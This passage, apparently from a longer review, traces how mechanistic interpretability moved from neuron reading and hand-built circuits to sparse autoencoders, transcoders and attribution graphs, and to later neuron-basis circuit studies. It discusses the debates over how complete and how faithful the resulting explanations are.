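However, other researchers later found that the probe could pick up a prominent feature unrelated to truth, and that its results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Other unsupervised methods did about as well when given the same pairs, so the pairs probably mattered more than the consistency rule. As with labelled neurons, a direction may separate the examples at hand, but a researcher who does not know how the model produces or uses it can easily mislabel it.

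The two sides of the 2023 dialogue drew different conclusions from this kind of risk. The sceptics thought people could gain moderate confidence in a method by seeing it work in many situations. Nanda expected such useful methods to exist, but wanted mechanistic work to check and explain them. In the later Redwood Research podcast, Greenblatt still favoured a higher level of description. He thought people could learn how crows make decisions without understanding crow neurons, and that the same might be true of AI systems.

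### Whether the work had stalled

Much of the most vivid evidence for a stall is recollection, mostly from two people at one organisation, Shlegeris and Greenblatt. They have since built a different research programme, which could affect how they remember the old one. But records from the time support the outline of their account. Redwood published its low scores in December 2022, a member of the causal scrubbing team wrote within months that the team had not known how to interpret the scores, and observers reported the move away from circuits by March 2023. There is less evidence of which of their reasons mattered most.

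By outward measures, the field was growing. The indirect object study and the modular addition study appeared at ICLR in 2023. Nanda and Chan both described them as the joint first papers on mechanistic interpretability at a leading machine learning conference. Other researchers cited the indirect object paper more than 100 times within 14 months. Nanda was training so many new researchers that he joked about his "new army".

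These are signs of interest and effort, but they do not show that explanations were becoming more complete, because a field can publish many more circuits while each one still leaves out half of what the model does. Some of the newer papers did go beyond earlier work. By the end of 2023, researchers had partly automated the search for circuits, applied patching to a 70-billion-parameter model and explained one of the negative heads that had puzzled Redwood.

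A standstill among researchers who read neurons or traced circuits would not have meant that interpretability as a whole had stalled. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe several technical and cultural meanings of the word "mechanistic". In the cultural sense, it refers to a community that developed largely apart from older research on interpreting language models. Chan noted that most interpretability work had always studied real models and tasks, and that the toy problems belonged mainly to the mechanistic branch.

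"Stalled" fairly describes the attempt to read MLP layers one neuron at a time. Anthropic had said in 2021 that it was making little progress, its change of architecture had not solved the problem, and Amodei uses nearly the same word. The word fits hand-built circuit analysis less well. Researchers could still find new circuits and learn from them, but they had not shown that such circuits would add up to a nearly complete account of what a language model does. Redwood had wanted that account and left when it seemed unlikely, while Nanda thought the partial results were worth having.

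## Sparse dictionary learning and the complaints it answered

Elhage and colleagues had given researchers a reason to look for features along directions that don't match any single neuron. But they still needed a way to find those directions in a real model, where nobody knows the features in advance. Between December 2022 and October 2023, teams at Conjecture, EleutherAI and Anthropic all reported results with the same tool, the sparse autoencoder.

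### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in a language model and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. Researchers train it on activations saved from the model, which itself stays unchanged. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns x into a list f, usually much longer than x, with one activation for each entry in the dictionary. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder adds these directions together in the amounts listed in f, which gives x̂, the rebuilt vector. The vectors b_e and b_d hold learned constants. Training minimises

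L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Without this sparsity term, a large enough dictionary could reconstruct x exactly using almost any set of directions, so training would not favor meaningful ones.

In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, feature 1 alone produces the activation (0.87, 0.5). A dictionary that uses the neurons' axes rebuilds it as 0.87 of neuron 1 plus 0.5 of neuron 2, so the activations add up to 1.37. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.87, 0.5) rebuilds it with that entry alone, at strength 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the smaller sparsity term, so training favours the true direction. The same applies to feature 2. Feature 3 already lies along an axis, so its activations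 add up to 1 with either dictionary.

The comparison is fair only if every direction has the same length. Otherwise training could double the length of each direction and halve each activation, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers therefore usually fix the length at 1.

The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. For a single feature of true strength 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1 − λ/2. The penalty can favor entries that the model doesn't use as separate features, too. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0, 1). The strengths of the two true directions add up to 2, while an extra entry pointing along (0, 1) would need a strength of only 1. If the pair occurs often enough and the dictionary has room, training may add an entry for the combination.

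Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mostly used one matrix for both steps, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should be close to the one that represents it. Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices. When Nanda trained his own version, the two directions for a feature had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 means identical. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still presents the method in nearly the form above.

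Anthropic tried several older, more powerful algorithms for dictionary learning, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder for two reasons. It could handle billions of activations, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They also worried that the stronger algorithms might recover features that the language model itself could not extract. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

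### The first dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning predates the problems with interpreting language model neurons. Neuroscientists used sparse coding to study the visual cortex in the 1990s, and others later applied it to word embeddings. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, fitting one dictionary to all the layers at once. According to Bricken and colleagues, that dictionary had fewer directions than the stream has dimensions. Under superposition, a model has more features than dimensions, so a dictionary that small could offer better axes but could not list all the features.

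Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, gave Anthropic's superposition results as their motive. They built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves, so they could check whether an autoencoder found them again. The measure was mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, they found the dictionary direction that pointed most nearly the same way, then averaged these best matches over all the features:

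MMCS = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(g_i, d_j)

Here g_i is a true feature, d_j is a learned direction, and a score of 1 means perfect recovery. A one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty was enough to recover features from the artificial data, contrary to some of the researchers' expectations.

Real activations were harder to work with than artificial data. In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on their work of early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge acknowledged that the interim report had shown substantial differences between the artificial data and data from a language model. They then tried a six-layer language model with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions, and the results looked much more like those from the artificial data. This was encouraging, but nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so they could not use the test that had worked so well on artificial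 data to establish whether the dictionary was right.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, moved to Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual stream and scored the results with OpenAI's automated labelling method. They compared 150 dictionary features with 150 of the stream's own coordinates, 150 random directions, and 150 directions each from principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

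The dictionary features scored far higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank in later ones. By layer 4 they did about as well as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that later features may be more complex, or may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the labelling model was not given, than by the text that activates them.

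The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The team listed the first five features from one early layer, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, and their scores averaged about 0.31. A feature for the letter W scored 0.55 and one for the number 5 scored 0.57, but one labelled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

The residual stream's coordinates are not neurons, and nobody had much reason to expect them to mean anything, so finding features that are easier to interpret than those coordinates is a fairly weak test. In the MLP layers, where the complaint about neurons arose, Cunningham and colleagues still found many features that were easier to interpret than neurons, but a lot of dictionary entries never activated. In some dictionaries with twice as many entries as neurons, fewer than half of the entries were active enough to score.

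Dictionaries with fewer features than the activation space has dimensions also produced features with high interpretability scores. A set of directions can therefore be easier to interpret than the original coordinates even when it is too small to undo superposition, so interpretability alone was not evidence for superposition. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately with features that were about as interpretable, which fits superposition better.

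The dictionaries also lost information. When the researchers replaced the smaller Pythia model's layer 2 activations with the reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. That is an increase in loss of ln(40/25), or about 0.47.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Anthropic studied a smaller model in much more detail. Its transformer had one layer and 512 MLP neurons, including the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and focused on one with 4,096. Of those 4,096 entries, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million. The team excluded both groups from its analysis, which left about 3,600 features.

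One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% at high activations and falls to 25% at the lowest. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part, so someone reading neurons would probably never have noticed that the model represented Arabic separately. A transformer trained from a different random start had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues said they picked this feature and three others because they were easy to check.

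To judge typical features, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The intervals were spread evenly from weak to strong because the team now thought its earlier study of softmax linear units had relied too much on the strongest activations. Each score combined his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched the activations and the effects on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable to the team.

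The difference is large, and the test was stricter than the one for softmax linear units, but the result rests on one rater from the team that built the dictionary. The explanations also fitted weaker activations less well than strong ones, which the researchers thought might mean that some directions were slightly off.

Two automated tests covered more features. In one, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron and then used it to predict activations on new text, again across the whole range of strengths. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In the other, Claude used the explanation to decide whether the feature or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is useful because the autoencoder never had access to a feature's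 effect on the output.

Nanda, then outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. Of his features, 4% corresponded closely to a single neuron, another 4% to between two and ten, and 92% were spread over many. But more than half of all the features almost never activated, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

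### Feature splitting

The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. With 512 entries, Anthropic's dictionary had one feature for base64, the encoding that had its own neuron in the softmax linear unit models. With 4,096 entries it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Two of the three features were easy to explain. One fires mostly on letters within base64 strings and the other on digits. The digit feature gives a much lower score to a digit as the next token, because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

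Such results suggest that splitting can reveal distinctions the model makes. In one of the larger dictionaries, however, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately and combine them. If so, the penalty on activations could have pushed the dictionary towards the combinations, the same effect as the extra entry along (0, 1) in the three-feature example. Bricken and colleagues thought the combined features were probably real to some extent, because a model can predict what follows "the" in a physics paper better than it could by adding up what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics.

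They supposed that there might be an ideal set of features, often in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of it. They also allowed that there might be no well-defined correct number of features. If so, researchers have to choose how finely to divide the model, much as they had to choose between heads and neurons when tracing a circuit. Greenblatt was more sceptical. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* he cited feature splitting to support his objection that the label "French" leaves out much of what a neuron with that label does.

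### Matching the method to the complaints

Dictionary learning most directly addressed the complaint that neurons were the wrong unit. It largely answered it for Anthropic's one-layer model, where features scored higher than neurons on interpretability with a human rater and in both automated tests. By the end of 2023, it had only partly answered the complaint for the MLP layers of deeper models, because so many of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionary entries there had stayed inactive.

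Researchers tracing circuits by hand also had to start with a hypothesis. They had to suspect that a model performed a task, write prompts for it, and choose a measure. An autoencoder can find features without any of this, including ones nobody would have looked for, such as a feature for base64 strings that encode text. But researchers still have to guess what each feature means, and to explain a particular behaviour, they still have to choose it and decide how to measure it.

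Dictionary learning partly answered a related complaint, that researchers chose easy tasks. Wang and colleagues had picked indirect object identification because it seemed to have discrete steps. A dictionary trained on general text covers whatever the text contains, and Anthropic's rater judged features that nobody had picked for being easy. But Anthropic had made much of the problem easier through its choice of model instead. It used a one-layer transformer, which its researchers called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", partly because such a model probably has fewer features and because their effects on the output are nearly additive.

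For labour, the method mostly offered a promise. Finding thousands of features took computing time instead of months of patching experiments, and a language model could write the first labels. Anthropic's human check still covered only 162 features and neurons. Larger models would also need much larger dictionaries. For a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as wide would have about 20 billion parameters:

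2 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 20,000,000,000

Bricken and colleagues thought that training such autoencoders might take more compute than training the original model. They added that even with a perfect dictionary, researchers would still have to turn a huge number of small findings into an understanding of the whole model.

OpenAI's automatic labels for neurons, published in May 2023, had mostly scored poorly, partly because the neurons had no short description. Dictionary features were easier to label, and the two lines of work joined almost at once. Within four months, Cunningham and colleagues had used OpenAI's scoring method, discussed the design of experiments with its authors, and received credits to run the models from OpenAI's researcher access programme. Dictionary features mostly answered the complaint about poor labels in Pythia's early layers and in Anthropic's small model, but hardly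 at all in Pythia's last layer. Cunningham's team also kept OpenAI's mixture of five strongly activating passages and five random ones, so its scores had the same bias towards overly broad labels that Huang and colleagues described. Scores on random passages alone were much lower, although the dictionary still did better than the alternatives. Anthropic reduced this problem by sampling the whole range of activations.

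None of this directly addressed Redwood's complaint that explanations covered too little of what a model does. When the Anthropic researchers replaced the MLP layer's activations with their main dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from the layer, measured against setting the layer to zero. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. These figures aren't comparable to the 35% for the standard account of induction heads, because the researchers fed the model the real feature activations, not activations predicted from the labels. The 79% therefore measures how much of the layer's benefit the features preserve, whether or not anyone can explain them. Using predicted activations would have come closer to Redwood's test, but the team estimated that simulating 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

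### Would better units make the explanations clean?

Supporters of dictionary learning could still hope, as Nanda did in the December 2023 dialogue, that the poor circuit results were a consequence of poor units. He added that "maybe this is naive". The argument depends on several claims:

1. A language model's computation is orderly when someone describes it in terms of the right features.
2. It looks disorderly because the units researchers have used mix those features together.
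3. A sparse autoencoder can find the features the model itself computes with.
4. Once researchers have them, the connections between features are few and simple enough to explain the model's behaviour to the precision they need.

Shlegeris replied that such an argument "requires a totally different justification" and cannot rest on circuit results that its supporters already concede are bad. If an explanation of a circuit recovers half of a model's performance, the score would be the same whether the missing half lay in features that the heads mix together or in thousands of small heuristics that no choice of units would simplify.

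The older work is still relevant despite his reply. Induction heads and the French neuron are some evidence that models contain recognisable structure, which supports a weak form of the claim that the computation is orderly. But they are not evidence that a dictionary will uncover the rest of that structure, and the failure to explain how Pythia looks up an athlete's sport is some evidence that it won't.

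By late 2023, the best independent support for this argument came from Anthropic's finding that directions in an MLP layer could be much easier to interpret than its neurons. But the hand-built circuits consisted mostly of attention heads, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established a clear example of superposition in attention heads. The argument therefore had the least support for the circuits whose scores had disappointed people most.

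In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers debated whether autoencoders find the features a model computes with. Nanda argued that if a dictionary has 16 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, and half of them are interpretable, then the layer has eight times as many interpretable directions as dimensions, which looks like clear evidence of superposition. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed. He imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half uses only those to draw the animal. An autoencoder trained on the second half might well return features such as "giraffe" and "elephant", although no computation in that half uses "giraffe" as a unit. Setting the fifty quantities by hand could produce a unicorn, even if the model had never been trained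 on one.

The sparsity penalty makes this plausible. If all fifty quantities had a strength of 1 along perpendicular directions, the penalty for listing them separately would be 50. For a single "giraffe" entry pointing along their sum, the penalty would be √50, or about 7. The entry would also pass the usual causal test, because adding its direction to the activations would move the fifty quantities towards their giraffe values, and the model would draw something like a giraffe.

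Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought the example fitted a drawing model better than a language model. A language model can do a vast number of things, but it does only a few on any one text. A dictionary of limited size has to cover them all, so it may not have room for a thousand separate animals and may do better to keep the fifty quantities. On this view, the features within a task could be sensible variables even though the penalty favours combinations. Which effect is stronger depends on the dictionary's size, and feature splitting suggests that larger dictionaries do favour more specific entries.

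Sam Marks proposed a partial test. If an autoencoder only picks up patterns in the text, it should also find good features in a language model with random weights. He, Aaron Mueller and David Bau had tried this on the MLP layers of the smallest Pythia model. The best features from the random model responded to single tokens, such as "man", and most of the others fired on more than a tenth of all tokens with no visible pattern. The features from the trained model looked much better. Bricken and colleagues got a similar result when they shuffled the weights of their transformer.

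Automated scores separated the two cases less clearly. Greenblatt pointed out in the comments that Anthropic's correlation scores were similar for the trained and the shuffled model, possibly because features for single tokens are easy to predict. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that common measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. People who looked directly at the features did see a difference between trained and random networks, but that comparison does not address Bushnaq's drawing model, which would also have been trained.

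### Other reasons for the appeal

The published reasons for turning to dictionary learning mostly concern neurons and superposition. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge started from Anthropic's superposition results. Cunningham and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with motivating their work and opened with the problem of polysemantic neurons. Anthropic's researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because changes to the architecture had failed and standard dictionary learning had overfitted. They credited Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating the method as one option among several.

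Neither Cunningham's team nor Anthropic's mentioned disappointment with hand-built circuits in their introductions. Cunningham and colleagues cited the indirect object study as an example of the field's aims, and used its task to test whether their features could locate a behaviour more precisely. Nanda's remarks in the dialogue come closest to linking the two frustrations, but he was defending a hope about autoencoders rather than explaining why he had started working on them.

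Striking examples probably also drew people to dictionary learning, though this has to be inferred because papers seldom state such motives. In a short announcement, Bricken and colleagues listed features for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, most of which were invisible to anyone looking at individual neurons. Anthropic also put every feature online and showed that holding a feature at a high value made the model write matching text. A reader could appreciate this in a few minutes, which is harder with a diagram of 26 attention heads. But the most memorable features are not a random sample, so the medians from the blinded rating are better evidence.

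The method also took little compute to try on small models, as Cunningham and colleagues emphasized in their conclusion. One of their training runs on Pythia took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. Each run produced a reconstruction error, a level of sparsity and thousands of features to inspect, so a newcomer could change one setting and see the effect. The team found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no setting that was plainly best. That left room for many further experiments, although the researchers also took it as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition.

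People could enter the field this way without a large laboratory. Before the September 2023 paper, several of its authors had posted a series of short reports, each repeating or slightly extending the last. Two of these researchers had grants from philanthropic funders, and Cunningham had help from MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. The paper appeared at ICLR the following year (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Nanda released two trained autoencoders, rough training code and a tutorial alongside his replication. The field was also growing. In an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Rob Wiblin said that mechanistic interpretability had gone from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years. His estimate covers the whole field, so we can't tell from it how many people came because of autoencoders.

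Anthropic's standing probably mattered as well, though the evidence is indirect. Its 2022 paper had described dictionary learning as a possible remedy before the Conjecture team tried it, and its researchers had written much of the earlier work that others were building on. The company also had its own reason to like the method. Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's programme would now depend on solving a hard engineering and scaling problem, and that the leading AI companies have a lot of expertise in such problems.

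## Whether circuit analysis became easier with dictionary features

At the end of 2023, Nanda could only hope that circuits looked messy because researchers had built them from the wrong units. If so, circuits built from dictionary features should be smaller and easier to find and understand, and should leave less of the behaviour unexplained. Researchers could test this once they had dictionaries for more of a model. Several groups have since built such circuits, and the prediction has held up better for size than for completeness.

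### Subject and verb in a small model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They wrote each activation as the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the dictionary missed. They kept the error term as a node in the circuit, so the sum equals the original activation exactly and the model behaves normally until someone changes a feature.

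Patching every feature one at a time would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

effect of feature a ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a in the altered sentence − a in the original)

The metric m compares the log-probabilities of two verb forms. The altered sentence changes the number of the subject, for example from "The teacher" to "The teachers". This gives an estimate for every feature at once. The team mostly used a slower but more accurate version that adds up gradients at ten points between the two activations.

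They tested four kinds of sentence, including "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" and not "do". With features as nodes, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When they used the coordinates of the same activation vectors instead, it took about 1,500 to account for half of the performance. Crowdworkers also rated the features as much easier to interpret than the coordinates.

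The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they were, since some of the nodes were error terms. Each error term is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and it may contain much of what the model uses. Errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that the team explained was also much less complete, with a faithfulness of only 0.21, because they had raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained to keep the labelling manageable. It showed a plausible algorithm, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the end of the intervening clause. But explaining most of the behaviour would have required labelling more nodes, as with the hand-built circuits.

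Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then inspected all 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. After further training on the original biased data, it reached 93.1%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. They tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

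This is one of the clearest gains from replacing neurons with dictionary features, because people had to understand the features to decide which ones to remove. They did so without labels that separated profession from gender, but the flaw they were looking for was fairly obvious and the model was small.

The team also reduced the dependence on hand-picked tasks. They automatically grouped passages of text by the model's activations or gradients, then traced a circuit for each group, which gave them thousands of circuits. The model used two separate mechanisms for one group of passages where the next word was "to". Finding circuits now took little effort, and most of the remaining work was interpreting them. The method did not label the features in these circuits, and the team described evaluating the circuits as an open problem.

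### Names and positions again

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, returned to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where researchers already knew roughly what the features should be. Redwood's hand-built circuit suggested three properties that matter: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The team built a dictionary directly from these labels. For each value of a property, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations over all the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately

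a ≈ average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

They changed John to another name by subtracting one of these vectors and adding another. They then compared the model's answer after this edit with its answer after replacing the whole activation with one from a sentence that contained the other name. The two answers agreed more than 80% of the time for every property and every part of the circuit they tested.

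This is good evidence that the heads represent the task in an orderly way. The team also considered it the first such decomposition of a realistic language model task that exhibits superposition. So for this task, it was reasonable to hope that the right units would make the computation look clean. But the team found those units using labels taken from the older circuit work, and they wanted to know whether a sparse autoencoder would find equally good ones without labels.

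The autoencoders did less well. With those trained only on sentences from the task, the team could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the single name, by editing up to six features. Those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits for a noticeable effect, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. The web-text autoencoders did no better on this test than task-specific autoencoders whose directions had stayed at their random starting values.

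Even so, the team found many features in both kinds of dictionary that they could describe clearly in terms of names and positions, and the descriptions matched Redwood's account of each head. A feature can therefore correspond closely to a concept without giving researchers an efficient way to change that concept in the model.

Makelov and colleagues also found two reasons why a dictionary might miss a variable that the model uses. In name mover head 10.0, the queries contain information about both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The task-specific autoencoders learned many features for the name that appears once and few for the repeated name, apparently because the vectors for the name that appears once are slightly longer. When the team shrank those vectors, features for the repeated name began to appear. The autoencoders also split the order of the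 names, which has only two values, into ten or more features that each fired on an arbitrary-looking subset of sentences. The team studied only one task and did not tune the autoencoders exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Autoencoder features also make it hard to trace a computation through an MLP layer, because each feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), circuits built this way either become unmanageably large or fail to separate the model's behavior on one input from its general behavior. The paper instead uses transcoders, which are wider layers trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time.

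Anthropic extended the idea in March 2025. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and every later one. The largest dictionary, for the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. To explain one prediction on one prompt, the researchers do the following:

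1. They run the model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and the numbers it uses to rescale vectors, which they then hold fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder features, and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. With the other parts fixed, this is the strength of the first feature times a constant weight, so the contributions to a feature simply add up.
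4. They remove the nodes and connections that matter least.
5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by suppressing or activating those groups in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found evidence of planning in rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and changing them changed how the line ended. They found such features in about half of the poems they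 examined.

Few people in 2023 would have expected results like these from a production model. The method also starts from a single prompt, so researchers don't have to design a matching altered sentence or guess the mechanism first. Researchers outside Anthropic can generate graphs for popular open models with the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

But Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and thought that even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers were therefore still selecting their tasks, but with fewer restrictions. In 2022 they had to start with a behaviour that seemed easy, whereas with the graphs they could try many behaviours and report the ones that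 worked.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none was good enough for all their explanations, so they grouped features by hand. They called this labour-intensive and thought it probably lost information. They needed to group features partly because of feature splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

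Pruning also forces the trade-off Redwood had faced with causal scrubbing. For a prompt asking for an acronym, a 27-node graph had a completeness score of 0.58, meaning roughly that its features and tokens supplied 58% of the important inputs. The score rose to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.87 with 236.

### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder only approximates the model's MLPs. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and left out the error terms. With their largest dictionary, this version predicted the same next token as the original model half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% in that model and 21.7% in Haiku.

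Adding error terms makes the copy match exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malicious code that was written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure is worrying for anyone who hopes to use the method on unusual inputs, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training.

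The graphs also don't explain why an attention head attended to one place over another, only what information it moved. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but leaves out how the second "Aunt" was matched with the first, which is the main step in the induction mechanism. The team conceded that this might be "seen as a kind of regression" from Anthropic's work in 2021. On a multiple-choice question, the graph also didn't explain how the model knew which answer was correct, whereas the Chinchilla study had at least partly explained how heads find the right letter.

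Attribution graphs therefore have roughly the opposite gap to the hand-built circuits, and they don't show whether better units would have completed those circuits. For the MLPs, the evidence is mixed. When the team studied how the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they traced a path from his name through features for basketball. But they grouped all the features that recognise the name into a single box, including polysemantic ones, one of which responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Google DeepMind had spent months trying to explain how a model gets from an athlete's name to his sport, without success, and the graph mostly leaves that step unexplained.

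Arithmetic shows how dictionary features can help circuit analysis when researchers can check them thoroughly. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the total and another to work out its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Researchers plotted how features respond across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, which does not fit the same pattern.

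These features are much easier to describe than neurons, but they amount to a collection of overlapping heuristics rather than a single procedure. The smaller model has 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition alone. For addition, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seem to have been right to expect large numbers of heuristics, and Anthropic seems to have been right to expect that better units would make a model's computation readable.

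### A better comparison with neurons

Much of the case for dictionaries rested on circuits in the neuron basis being too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, argued that earlier studies had used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of the MLP's output to the residual stream, but nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates distinct units.

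Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb test in Llama 3.1 8B, a model over 100 times larger. Circuits built from actual MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP output. Using neurons removed most of the advantage of autoencoder features, and a better way of estimating importance removed the rest. The new method treats each nonlinear part of the model as a fixed multiplication while calculating gradients, so it needs only one backward pass instead of the older method's ten. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb. The neurons also did well when the team traced them without altered sentences. Tests on two Gemma models supported this conclusion.

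Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. This weakens the argument that researchers needed dictionaries to find small circuits. The neurons may still be polysemantic, since sentences about athletes and managers may involve only one of a neuron's several roles.

The neurons were still difficult to interpret. The team traced the Dallas question in a version of Llama and found 257 important neurons, using labels that another model had written. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same kinds of groups Anthropic had found. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. But of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The team also reported little about the 234 neurons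 they set aside.

The team could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in a majority of 50 questions about state capitals by changing a single neuron. Huang and colleagues had found no task in which replacing one neuron changed a model's behaviour, so their earlier finding does not hold everywhere.

Anthropic's own comparison had favoured features by a wide margin, but it included only neurons whose activations were above a threshold. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had reported the simpler test of running the same tracing method on all the neurons. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also pruned connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. A follow-up system, ADAG, tries to automate the description of circuits.

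### Training the model to be readable

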